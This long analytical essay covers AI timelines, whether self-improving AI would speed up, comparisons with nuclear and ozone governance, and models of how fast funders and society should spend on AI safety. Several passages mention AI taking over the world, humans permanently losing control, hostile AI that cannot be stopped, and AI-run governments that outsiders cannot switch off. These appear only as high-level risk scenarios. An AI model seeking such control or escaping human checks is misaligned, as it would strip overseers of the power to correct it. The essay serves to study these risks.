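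Progress had already sped up once before the loss curve bent. In April Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers developed those models, so this acceleration does not show that AI is improving itself. The next year should provide a better test, because the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is gone if OpenAI was using one up, but continue or get steeper if a feedback loop has begun.

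### Whether the loop would speed up

Good's idea of an intelligence explosion assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier to reach. But the easiest improvements usually come first, so later ones take more work. Economists describe the balance between these two effects with a number, *r*, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

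Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as good does twice as much research. Each doubling of software then takes as long as the last if *r* is exactly 1, less time if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Time to make AI software about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 510 years |
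| 0.8 | 12 years |
| 1 | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 3 years |
| 2 | 20 months |

Small errors in *r* therefore make an enormous difference, and nobody has measured it with AI doing the research and the number of chips fixed. The existing data come from years when people did the research and the supply of chips kept growing. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) examines one way these data could mislead. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs, so part of the measured progress in software is due to more chips, and would stop if the number of chips were fixed. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, before the scale has changed much. This is a guess about what companies do in private, and he asks them to publish the data.

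The model also assumes that research needs only thinking. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, writes that self-improvement could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". He does not think anyone knows which. He puts the chance of AI being able to do 90% of office and other knowledge work at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

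Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is possible but unlikely. Yudkowsky imagined a single program rewriting its own code, but Ord describes a gradual loop in which thousands of researchers work with AI systems, and AI takes over coding and simple experiments first. He doubts that coding is what holds research back. Researchers also have to choose experiments and invent new designs, and he does not think current systems have shown that they can do this. The biggest recent advances have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and a model can practise millions of times. An AI could not practise running a café this way without running many real cafés at a loss.

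His median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years away to more than a hundred. He cannot rule out that it is only nine months away. He thinks this uncertainty calls for preparing for both early and late arrival. If some experts expect a volcano to erupt within a year and others expect it in ten, the town below needs both an evacuation plan and a wall to divert the lava.

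AI researchers have long been divided on whether AI makes the next few years special. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The median respondent saw a 20% chance that human-level AI would dramatically speed up technological progress within two years of its arrival, and an 80% chance within thirty. These figures had hardly changed since 2016, so they do not reflect the recent evidence.

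A slower loop could still shorten the time to act. Ord's example is AI making five years' progress in one year. People learned to make cars and guns safer by living with weaker versions first, and a jump like this would skip the failures that teach such lessons. It could also stretch a company's one-year lead to many years and give its rivals a reason to take more risks.

### A century of progress in a decade

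An intelligence explosion would matter most to the long-run future if it spread beyond AI to the rest of science. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They argue that even if AI improved at half its present rate, it could overtake all human researchers combined in its contribution to technology and then grow another millionfold within ten years, or about fourfold a year.

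The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s. At fourfold a year, the same growth would take a little over two years. But the rise brought no lasting increase in productivity growth, because new ideas became harder to find. Research effort therefore has to grow quickly just to keep progress steady, and the argument holds only if AI adds effort much faster than ideas get harder to find.

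Much of science cannot be rushed. MacAskill expects rapid progress in mathematics and computer science, where researchers need few physical experiments. Progress would be slower in medicine, where drugs have to go through human trials, and an ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan would take about seventy years. "A century in a decade" is therefore likely to mean several centuries' progress in some fields and perhaps ten years' in others.

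This unevenness worries him. In the interview he imagined that the last hundred years had happened in ten, while people and governments thought at their usual speed. The bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted a little over a day. Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the crisis, thought they would probably have made far riskier decisions with 24 hours instead of 13 days. MacAskill favours slowing down an intelligence explosion, though he says faster progress could still be good overall.

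### Which choices would last

MacAskill thinks a century of hurried decisions could be decisive because some mistakes would be hard for later generations to correct. Past rulers and founders who tried to make their values permanent failed because they died and their successors interpreted their wishes differently. The American constitution has lasted over two centuries because it is hard to amend, but judges still change how they read it. A government run by AI would avoid this problem because the AI's owners could copy its goals exactly, keep backups, and restore any copy that drifted.

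The technical part of this argument is plausible, since computers already copy data without errors. The political part is less certain, because one group would have to gain enough power to impose such a system and keep outsiders from switching it off. That is more likely if one company or government gets many years ahead, so this step depends heavily on how fast the loop runs.

Many problems can also wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people could leave much of their list to well-behaved superintelligent AI, which would handle it better. The exceptions are choices that people will make before they have that help, including who controls the first powerful systems and what legal standing AI should have. MacAskill suggests that early laws on AI could expire after twenty years, so that first attempts don't become permanent by default. This would be an easy precaution, provided that lawmakers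 were still free to decide by then.

Suppose someone thinks AI has a 50% chance of taking over most AI research within ten years, a 40% chance of causing an explosion if it does, and a 50% chance of locking in important choices if there is an explosion. They should then give the whole sequence a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). That is too low to justify confident talk of a decisive decade, but high for an event of this kind.

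### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind these steps. They agree that AI will be important, as electricity and the internet were, but expect it to transform society over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products with it, and from people and organisations learning to use those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned buildings and working routines around it. A 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use came to at most 3.5% of working hours.

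Narayanan and Kapoor also think that intelligence alone gives an AI little power. A system can do only what people let it do, and companies can limit it with audits, monitoring and restricted access, as they do with other risky machinery. They advise governments to make society more resilient rather than adopt drastic restrictions based on one uncertain forecast.

Their argument is stronger for the economy as a whole than for AI research, which takes place inside a few companies that adopt new AI faster than anyone else. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of AI agents in October at $2,400 a day. If those companies could build far more capable systems, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not stop them. Scott Alexander makes a similar point on Astral Codex Ten. His rough median estimates are that AI will take about ten years to go from being able to do most knowledge work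 to doing half of it, but only about four to surpass the best human experts in most fields.

In *Import AI 458*, a newsletter issue from May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also argues that AI will not stay a normal technology. He thinks an AI able to design its own successor could exist within two years, though the dated predictions in the same essay put it in December 2028. His description of work at Anthropic gives some support to both sides. Claude now writes most of the code, so staff spend more of their time checking what it produces. Checking is the kind of slow human step that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to limit the pace, and Clark says that people often slow the AI down.

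In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with several *AI 2027* authors. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it reached a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether AI can soon do the parts of research that still need people. This is a factual question that the companies' own figures will help to answer.

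### How AI compares with the bomb and the ozone layer

The nuclear and ozone cases suggest what decides whether governments use an opening in time.

| | Atomic weapons, 1945–49 | CFCs, 1974–87 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | One country, with a rival four years behind | A few chemical companies | A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Checking compliance | Inspectors inside secret plants | Air samples taken anywhere | Data centres are easy to find, but what they compute is not |
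| Substitutes | None that gave the same military power | Affordable, and profitable for the main producer | Weaker or narrower AI, at a large cost to the companies |
| Visible harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | The ozone hole, 11 years after the first warning | Limited compared with the harms people fear |
| Speed | Four years to a second nuclear power | Gases build up over decades | Unknown, possibly months |

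As in the ozone case, only a few companies produce advanced AI. They depend on even fewer companies for advanced chips and the machines that make them, so governments could regulate those suppliers too. But AI is more like the bomb in how hard it would be to replace. Advanced AI is nearly all of OpenAI's business, whereas CFCs were a sideline for DuPont, and the American and Chinese governments both expect military advantages from AI.

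Pachocki's proposal would provide a common measure for checking AI companies' compliance, as air samples did for CFCs, but TheZvi points out that scores are hard to compare between models that train on different data or divide text differently. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips each year.

Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly. He says the superpowers cut bombers in half and left them on runways, where the other side's spy planes could see them, to prove they had reduced their fleets. The United States and China could similarly destroy matching numbers of chips. But he adds that people came up with such ideas only after working on the problem for a long time.

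Visible harm led governments to act in both earlier cases, though Hiroshima did not produce a treaty. Alexander thinks there is about an even chance that, before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI, a disaster will frighten people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks frightened them about terrorism. He gives talks between the United States and China a 15% chance of producing a good pause if they began today. Ord is more hopeful because he thinks leaders who can see a danger to their own families will need less persuading.

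The biggest difference between AI and ozone is speed. If a century of progress were compressed into a decade, the 13 years between the first ozone warning and the Montreal Protocol would shrink to about 16 months, and the treaty's four-yearly reviews would have to happen every five months. If Ord's gradual loop is more accurate, starting with a weak rule and strengthening it, as with ozone, could still work.

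This evidence supports some of the four parts of the closing-window claim better than others. The best-supported part is that an opening exists, because a few companies control the most advanced systems and OpenAI and Anthropic are already discussing shared limits. The nuclear case gives some support to the claim that the opening would be hard to regain, since governments never again came close to sharing control of uranium. It is harder to judge whether an agreement would change the outcome, because no one has yet tried to enforce one on AI.

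The date is the weakest part of the argument. Ord's 80% range runs from about three years to more than a century, Kokotajlo's median has moved both later and earlier, and nobody knows whether *r* is above or below 1. A leading company whose AI did nearly all of its research, including choosing the experiments, would be a better warning sign than any particular year. Anthropic's 26% is well short of that, but it was below 1% six months earlier.

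## When to spend on AI safety if the window may be closing

Nobody knows when the critical moment for AI will come, or whether there will be one, but anyone with money for AI safety still has to decide how much to spend this year. The usual argument for saving the money is compound interest. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good* gives the example of a donor who invests $1,000 in the stock market instead of giving it away. At 5% a year, it grows to about $125,000 after 100 years and about $17 million after 200, the same 17,000-fold growth MacAskill cites.

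The world economy will grow too, so the fund's share of it is a better measure. MacAskill calculates that if investments grow one percentage point a year faster than the economy, the share rises sevenfold in 200 years. A longtermist also loses little by waiting, because the future they hope to influence could last billions of years.

A patient donor's decision also depends on other donors. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, studied a donor who shares a cause with less patient funders and whose spending affects when those funders spend. If they would have paid for this year's work anyway, a patient donor who pays for it may only free them to spend elsewhere, and might do better to save.

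One objection to waiting is that recipients can invest too. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, a forum post from December 2025, describes a hypothetical donor who gives $10 billion to poor people, who invest it at 7% a year and have $8.68 trillion a century later. If they spend it instead, they presumably need it more now. This argument is good for cash gifts but weaker for AI safety, where the people who would benefit from waiting may not have been born. However, a donor could give a research institute an endowment and let it choose when to spend.

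Waiting to spend works only if the money still exists when the donor's successors want it, still serves the donor's purpose, and can still make a difference. The last condition fails if a critical moment comes first. If people permanently lost control of AI in 2031, for example, a fund meant for 2226 would have achieved nothing, whatever its rate of return.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder has 100 units of money, and there is a probability *p* that the critical moment comes early, when only early spending counts. Otherwise it comes twelve years later. By then the unspent money has grown 1.8-fold, at 5% a year, and all spending counts, early or late. Suppose also that the benefit is the square root of the amount spent. A funder who spends *x* units early can expect a benefit of

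*p* · √*x* + (1 − *p*) · √(*x* + 1.8(100 − *x*))

This is greatest when *x* = 180*p*² / (0.64(1 − *p*)² + 0.8*p*²), or 100 if the formula gives more than that.

| Chance that the moment comes early | Best early spending | Benefit lost by spending nothing early | Benefit lost by spending everything early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1% | 18% |
| 20% | 16 | 4% | 10% |
| 30% | 42 | 10% | 4% |
| 40% | 80 | 20% | Under 1% |
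| 50% | 100 | 33% | None |

Moderate changes in *p*, the probability of the early case, shift the answer from saving most of the money to spending most of it. The last unit spent early adds one unit in the early case and loses 0.8 units in the late one, so the funder should spend everything early if *p* is greater than 0.8 × (1 − *p*), or about 44%. Forecasts of AGI have moved substantially within a few months, so the same careful person could have reached very different answers in January and April.

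Being somewhat wrong loses much less of the benefit. A funder who cannot choose between 20% and 40% could spend 42 units early and lose less than 2% of the possible benefit, whichever figure is right. The large losses come from committing the whole budget on the assumption of one date.

The example assumes a hard deadline. Suppose instead that money spent after an early deadline is still half as effective. A unit saved for twelve years then does 0.9 units of good in the early case (1.8 × 0.5), nearly as much as a unit spent now. The funder should therefore spend nothing early unless *p* is above about 85%. So people who agree about the date can still disagree about spending if one expects the opportunity to vanish and the other expects it to become more expensive.

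The best amount to spend early also depends on the rate of return. If the savings tripled in twelve years instead of growing 1.8-fold, the best early spending at 40% would fall from 80 units to 27.

### Published models of how fast to spend

The best-known attempt to answer this question for AI is Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). It models a single funder controlling all the money that effective altruists had set aside for AI risk, about $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over the people building AI, and invests the rest. Returns diminish, past work can go out of date, and influence can become more expensive as others compete for it. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so extra money helps a lot at middling levels of spending but little at low or high levels.

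They then calculated the spending schedule with the best overall chance of success, given the probability of AGI arriving in each year. The table shows the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, with ranges where they report more than one figure.

| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
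| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

They estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year, which was below the best rate in every case. If safety is hard, the funder should spend fastest when AGI is near and slowest when it is far off. The S-shaped curve probably explains this, since a small budget cannot reach the steep part at once, but a funder with decades available can save until the budget is large enough.

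The best schedule does 39% better than spending 4% a year forever if safety is of medium difficulty and the median date is 2030, but under 2% better if safety is hard and the date is 2050. It generally does only 5 to 15% better than simply spending whatever the fund earns each year. Cook and Corlouer base these results on their own guesses about returns, and acknowledge that their model deals poorly with research that others pay for.

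They also considered a "fire alarm" that sounds shortly before AGI, so that the funder knows when AGI is coming and can spend what remains. An alarm that let the funder spend 10% of its money over the last six months improved the results by 36%, and one that allowed 20% over the last year improved them by 56%. The best rate of early spending also went up, even though an alarm might seem like a reason to save more beforehand.

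Saved money can also be lost. In work published on 24 October 2022, Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, filed for bankruptcy 18 days later, and grantees lost money they had expected for years ahead. A model with a steady rate of return leaves out the risk of such a loss, and that risk favours spending sooner or at least not keeping a cause's money in one place.

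Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model and gives lower figures. In the model, everyone dies if donors have not paid for enough safety research by the time AGI arrives, and nobody knows how much is enough. Donors choose their spending once a decade. If the median date for AGI is 2050, they should spend at most about 3% of their money a year. If the median is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1 to 2% after that if AGI has not arrived. If the median is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years.

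Much of the gap between the models' spending rates probably comes from what leftover money is worth in each. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about whether AGI goes well, so any money left over is wasted. Dickens's donors can spend it on other good things if they survive. In an earlier draft without that option, they spent far more each decade, and sometimes everything. Anyone who believes that money will be nearly useless after AGI, or that the owners of AI will have plenty of it, should prefer the higher rates.

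Inside an AI company, the scarce resource is computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that uses 50% of its computing power to make its AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. In the model, the dangerous period lasts 18 months, from when AI can do all the coding to when it surpasses the best human experts. What safety researchers learn reduces the danger from then on, so the same amount of work prevents more harm if done early.

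In the main case, customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have had during those months, mostly early on, and the company uses that computing power for safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk is lower to begin with. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. The conclusion about timing is more general. In the growth models of Aschenbrenner and others, a society moves resources into safety as it gets richer, whereas Gan's company should put more into safety early and less later, partly because its danger has an end date.

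### How much society should spend

Donors control a small part of the world's money, so how much whole countries should spend is a separate question. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. American officials value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head.

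Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, works out the best level of spending on AI safety. In his main case, there is a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. At most half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best annual share is 16.9% if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty years away, because spending can build up for longer. These figures leave out future generations, and counting one as large as the present generation raises the main figure to 29.5%.

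These results are very sensitive to how well the spending works. Jones multiplies the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's output would remove (0.5), the number of years (10), and what people would pay to avoid that risk, as a share of a year's output (0.6). The product is 3. If it were below 1, society should spend nothing, and it would fall to 0.6 if the spending were a fifth as effective. When Jones ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output but was zero in a third of them.

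In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount to spend on AI safety was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and at least 1% of American output, or more than $310 billion a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly calculates that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption a year, even using the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimates of the risk. Both calculations are good evidence that society spends too little, but they do not show that it could usefully spend hundreds of billions of dollars next year.

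### When to launch superintelligence

When to spend on safety is a separate question from when to launch the technology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what launch date would be best for people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that went well would cure ageing and give them about 1,400 years. If the only choices were to launch now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of annihilation was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

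People could also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Each year of waiting lowers living people's chance of reaching the launch by roughly 2.4%, after allowing for the small yearly risk of dying after it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year's research raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion. If the risk of an unsafe launch starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, Bostrom puts the best delay at 9.4 years, after which the risk is still about 19%. If research halves the risk each year, the best delay is 3.9 years and the remaining risk is about 3%. Better safety research therefore makes the best launch both earlier and safer, which strengthens the case for spending on it before the launch.

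Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The answer depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom leaves out future generations and says a full judgement would have to include other considerations. A longtermist would be reluctant to accept a 19% risk of losing the whole future in exchange for a few years. Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a one-off risk only if it is below 0.28%, partly because the planner expects AI to bring faster growth rather than centuries of extra life, and extra income matters less to people who are already rich.

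### Safety money in 2026

The claim that donors spend too slowly was easier to make in 2022 than it is now. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. It said it was increasing its funding because transformative AI may arrive soon and the world is not ready.

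Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders. Its figures are often best guesses, and some grants appear twice because one funder gave to another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100m |
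| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven others | About $32m | $138m |
| Total | About $570m | About $1,850m |

The total has roughly tripled in a year, though it is still well under 1% of the $310 billion that Jones suggests for the United States alone. The table leaves out most of what governments and AI companies spend on safety work. Some of the expected money may arrive late. In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

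Much more money may follow. The Next Web reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion of philanthropic assets. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive says that if donors spent 10% of such assets a year, they would spend about four or five times as much as the Gates Foundation. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

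Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval. Only part of the fund will go to safety. The uses it mentions are donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

The case for saving is weaker if much more money is expected soon. If the benefit of spending grows with the square root of the total spent, a tenfold rise in that total makes an extra dollar about a third as useful. A dollar saved at 5% a year would take about 24 years to grow enough to make up the difference. A small donor who expects others to give billions in 2028 therefore has a good reason to give in 2026.

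That money may not arrive, though. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought the chance was not low and reported that Claude put it at 10%. Donors who hold AI shares have some protection, since their wealth would tend to fall when AI progress stalled and the need was less urgent. But Chen also raises the possibility that a government would shut a company down, in which case shareholders could lose their money while AI remained dangerous.

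The Next Web worries that if AI companies' share prices determine how much money their critics get, those critics may hesitate to support policies that would lower the prices. Coefficient has taken one precaution against this. According to Manifund, when Coefficient invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it gives the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity with no stake in AI policy.

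People who can spend the money well are also scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of this has to pass through a tiny number of advisers. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement and may overstate the shortage, but Dickens's model assumes that donors can instantly turn money into research at any scale, which real donors cannot do. Training people to run and judge projects takes years, so spending on training has to start before the rest.

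### Which work should come early

Different kinds of safety work are best done at different times, so "spend now or later" is too coarse a choice. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argued that people see distant dangers poorly. Someone who spends a decade on a particular safety method may find that the danger took another form, that others would have done the work anyway, or that new tools have made it easy. This "nearsightedness" is a reason to leave detailed work until the danger is close.

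Other kinds of work are more valuable early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if someone corrects it soon. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. Recruitment can compound, and some research can't start until earlier research is finished. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much as it would be later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real or attracts other researchers.

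Ord based his 2014 advice on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. He proposed spending a decade building and steering the field before concentrating on particular risks, and that decade ended in 2024. If a field grows by 20% a year, effort put into growth multiplies about 95-fold in 25 years but only 2.5-fold in five. So someone who expects AGI within five years should do much less recruiting, relative to direct work, than Ord advised.

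Work that prepares for an early arrival of AI also can't be put off until later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that if AI comes in fifty years, many others will have time to work on its safety, but if it comes soon, only the people already working can help. Because returns diminish, an extra hour does more good where fewer people will ever contribute. He assumed that the chance of solving the problem grows with the logarithm of the total work, so the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to the total.

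He then compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that, using median estimates from his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought the early case was 0.22 times as likely. But they expected work aimed at it to be 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see the problem more clearly, and they expected the early case to receive a tenth as much work in total. By this calculation (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), extra work on the early case is about three times as valuable.

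In a second model, which includes only how present work attracts future work, the later case is about one and a half times as valuable as the early one. Individual guesses for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, so the figures are rough. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the two cases were of similar value, but leaned slightly towards more work on the early one.

If his colleagues' other estimates still hold, early work is the better choice in both models once an early arrival is more than a third as likely as a later one. Many forecasters now think it is at least that likely. Even so, not everyone should work on the nearest date. A five-year project with a 50% chance of coming too late is still worth five times as much as a quick project if it would do ten times as much good when it succeeds. A person with a rare chance to build an institution should probably take it, while others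 work on what may matter next year.

### What people can leave to later AI

In 2014, people could expect human researchers to do the later work. Now AI systems may do much of it, which strengthens Ord's argument for postponing detailed work. Tasks that take a few hours and have answers a computer can check are the safest to postpone, because AI already does many of them and is improving quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and think people could leave many long-run problems to well-behaved superintelligent AI.

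People who plan to have well-behaved AI do the safety research need to know beforehand whether they can trust its results, and they cannot leave that check to the same AI. They first need methods for testing AI systems, people who understand those methods, and security that stops anyone from stealing the systems.

Cheap AI labour also makes it easier to spend a reserve quickly. Hiring and training a thousand researchers in six months would be nearly impossible, but a funder might be able to rent equivalent AI agents within days, if AI companies had computing power to spare. That makes a reserve like the one in Cook and Corlouer's fire alarm more useful than it was in 2022. But a funder who waited for the alarm might have to outbid customers and the companies' own researchers for computing power, so an advance agreement to buy it could be worth more than the cash.

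### What the atomic and ozone cases suggest

Preparing plans costs little compared with the harm that lacking them can do. American officials began their detailed plan for controlling the bomb only in 1946, and by that summer they had largely given up on an agreement. Governments may ask for a workable AI treaty with equally little notice, for example after an accident, and donors can pay people to draft and test one now. Coefficient's chief executive similarly argues in Semafor that philanthropy should pay for technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, partly because regulators could later hire the same people.

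Measurement also has to start early, because no one can go back and collect records after the damage appears. British scientists were able to find the ozone hole only because their station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s. For AI, this means regularly taking comparable measurements of what systems can do and how much of their own development they carry out. It also means finding out whether rivals can inspect one another. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for leading AI companies that start inspecting each other's systems for security risks. Even a failed attempt would show the obstacles, which the negotiators of 1946 had to discover during the talks.

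The ozone treaty's built-in reviews suggest writing first rules that are easy to tighten. The same approach suits donors, since a one-year grant with an agreed review is easier to correct than a ten-year commitment. It helps little when the first step is hard to undo, such as publishing a dangerous method or building a large new industry.

### The costs of false urgency

Even well-meant early spending commits people to problems they may have misunderstood, which Ord calls nearsightedness. In the worked example, a funder who spends everything when the chance of an early moment is only 10% loses 18% of the possible benefit, while one who spends nothing loses 1%. Spending everything loses less than spending nothing when the chance is 40%, but the 10% case shows that always treating the alarm as real is not a safe default.

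Fast growth also strains organisations and the people who rely on them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended about $63 million. Its chief executive later said that the process had caused confusion, a backlash from some evaluators and delayed decisions. When FTX collapsed, some people who had left other work or started organisations because they expected years of funding had to find new support at the same time as everyone else.

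Credibility is harder to replace than money. Cotton-Barratt warned that if work on an early arrival of AI grew large and seemed confident, its supporters would look silly when the date passed without AI arriving, and it would be harder to get attention for a danger that came later. Even a correct estimate can look foolish afterwards. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, it probably won't, and people looking back will tend to think there was never any chance. He thought fear of this embarrassment probably leads people to do too little early work, so the harm from false alarms has to be weighed against the harm from doing too little.

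The worst mistakes come from drastic or irreversible acts. Russell cited a closing window to argue for threatening war, and American officials cited one to justify new missiles. The same reasoning could lead an AI company to race because it believes a less careful rival will otherwise win. If that belief is wrong, the race itself creates the danger. Urgent spending on training researchers or testing safeguards needs much less evidence, because most of the benefit remains even if the critical moment comes later than expected.

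A funder can reduce both kinds of error by deciding in advance which events would lead it to spend the rest of its money, such as a company's AI doing nearly all of its research or a theft of its most capable system. The event has to come early enough for the money to do some good, and a theft may come too late. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder has six months to a year after the alarm, but nobody knows whether a real alarm would leave that much time.
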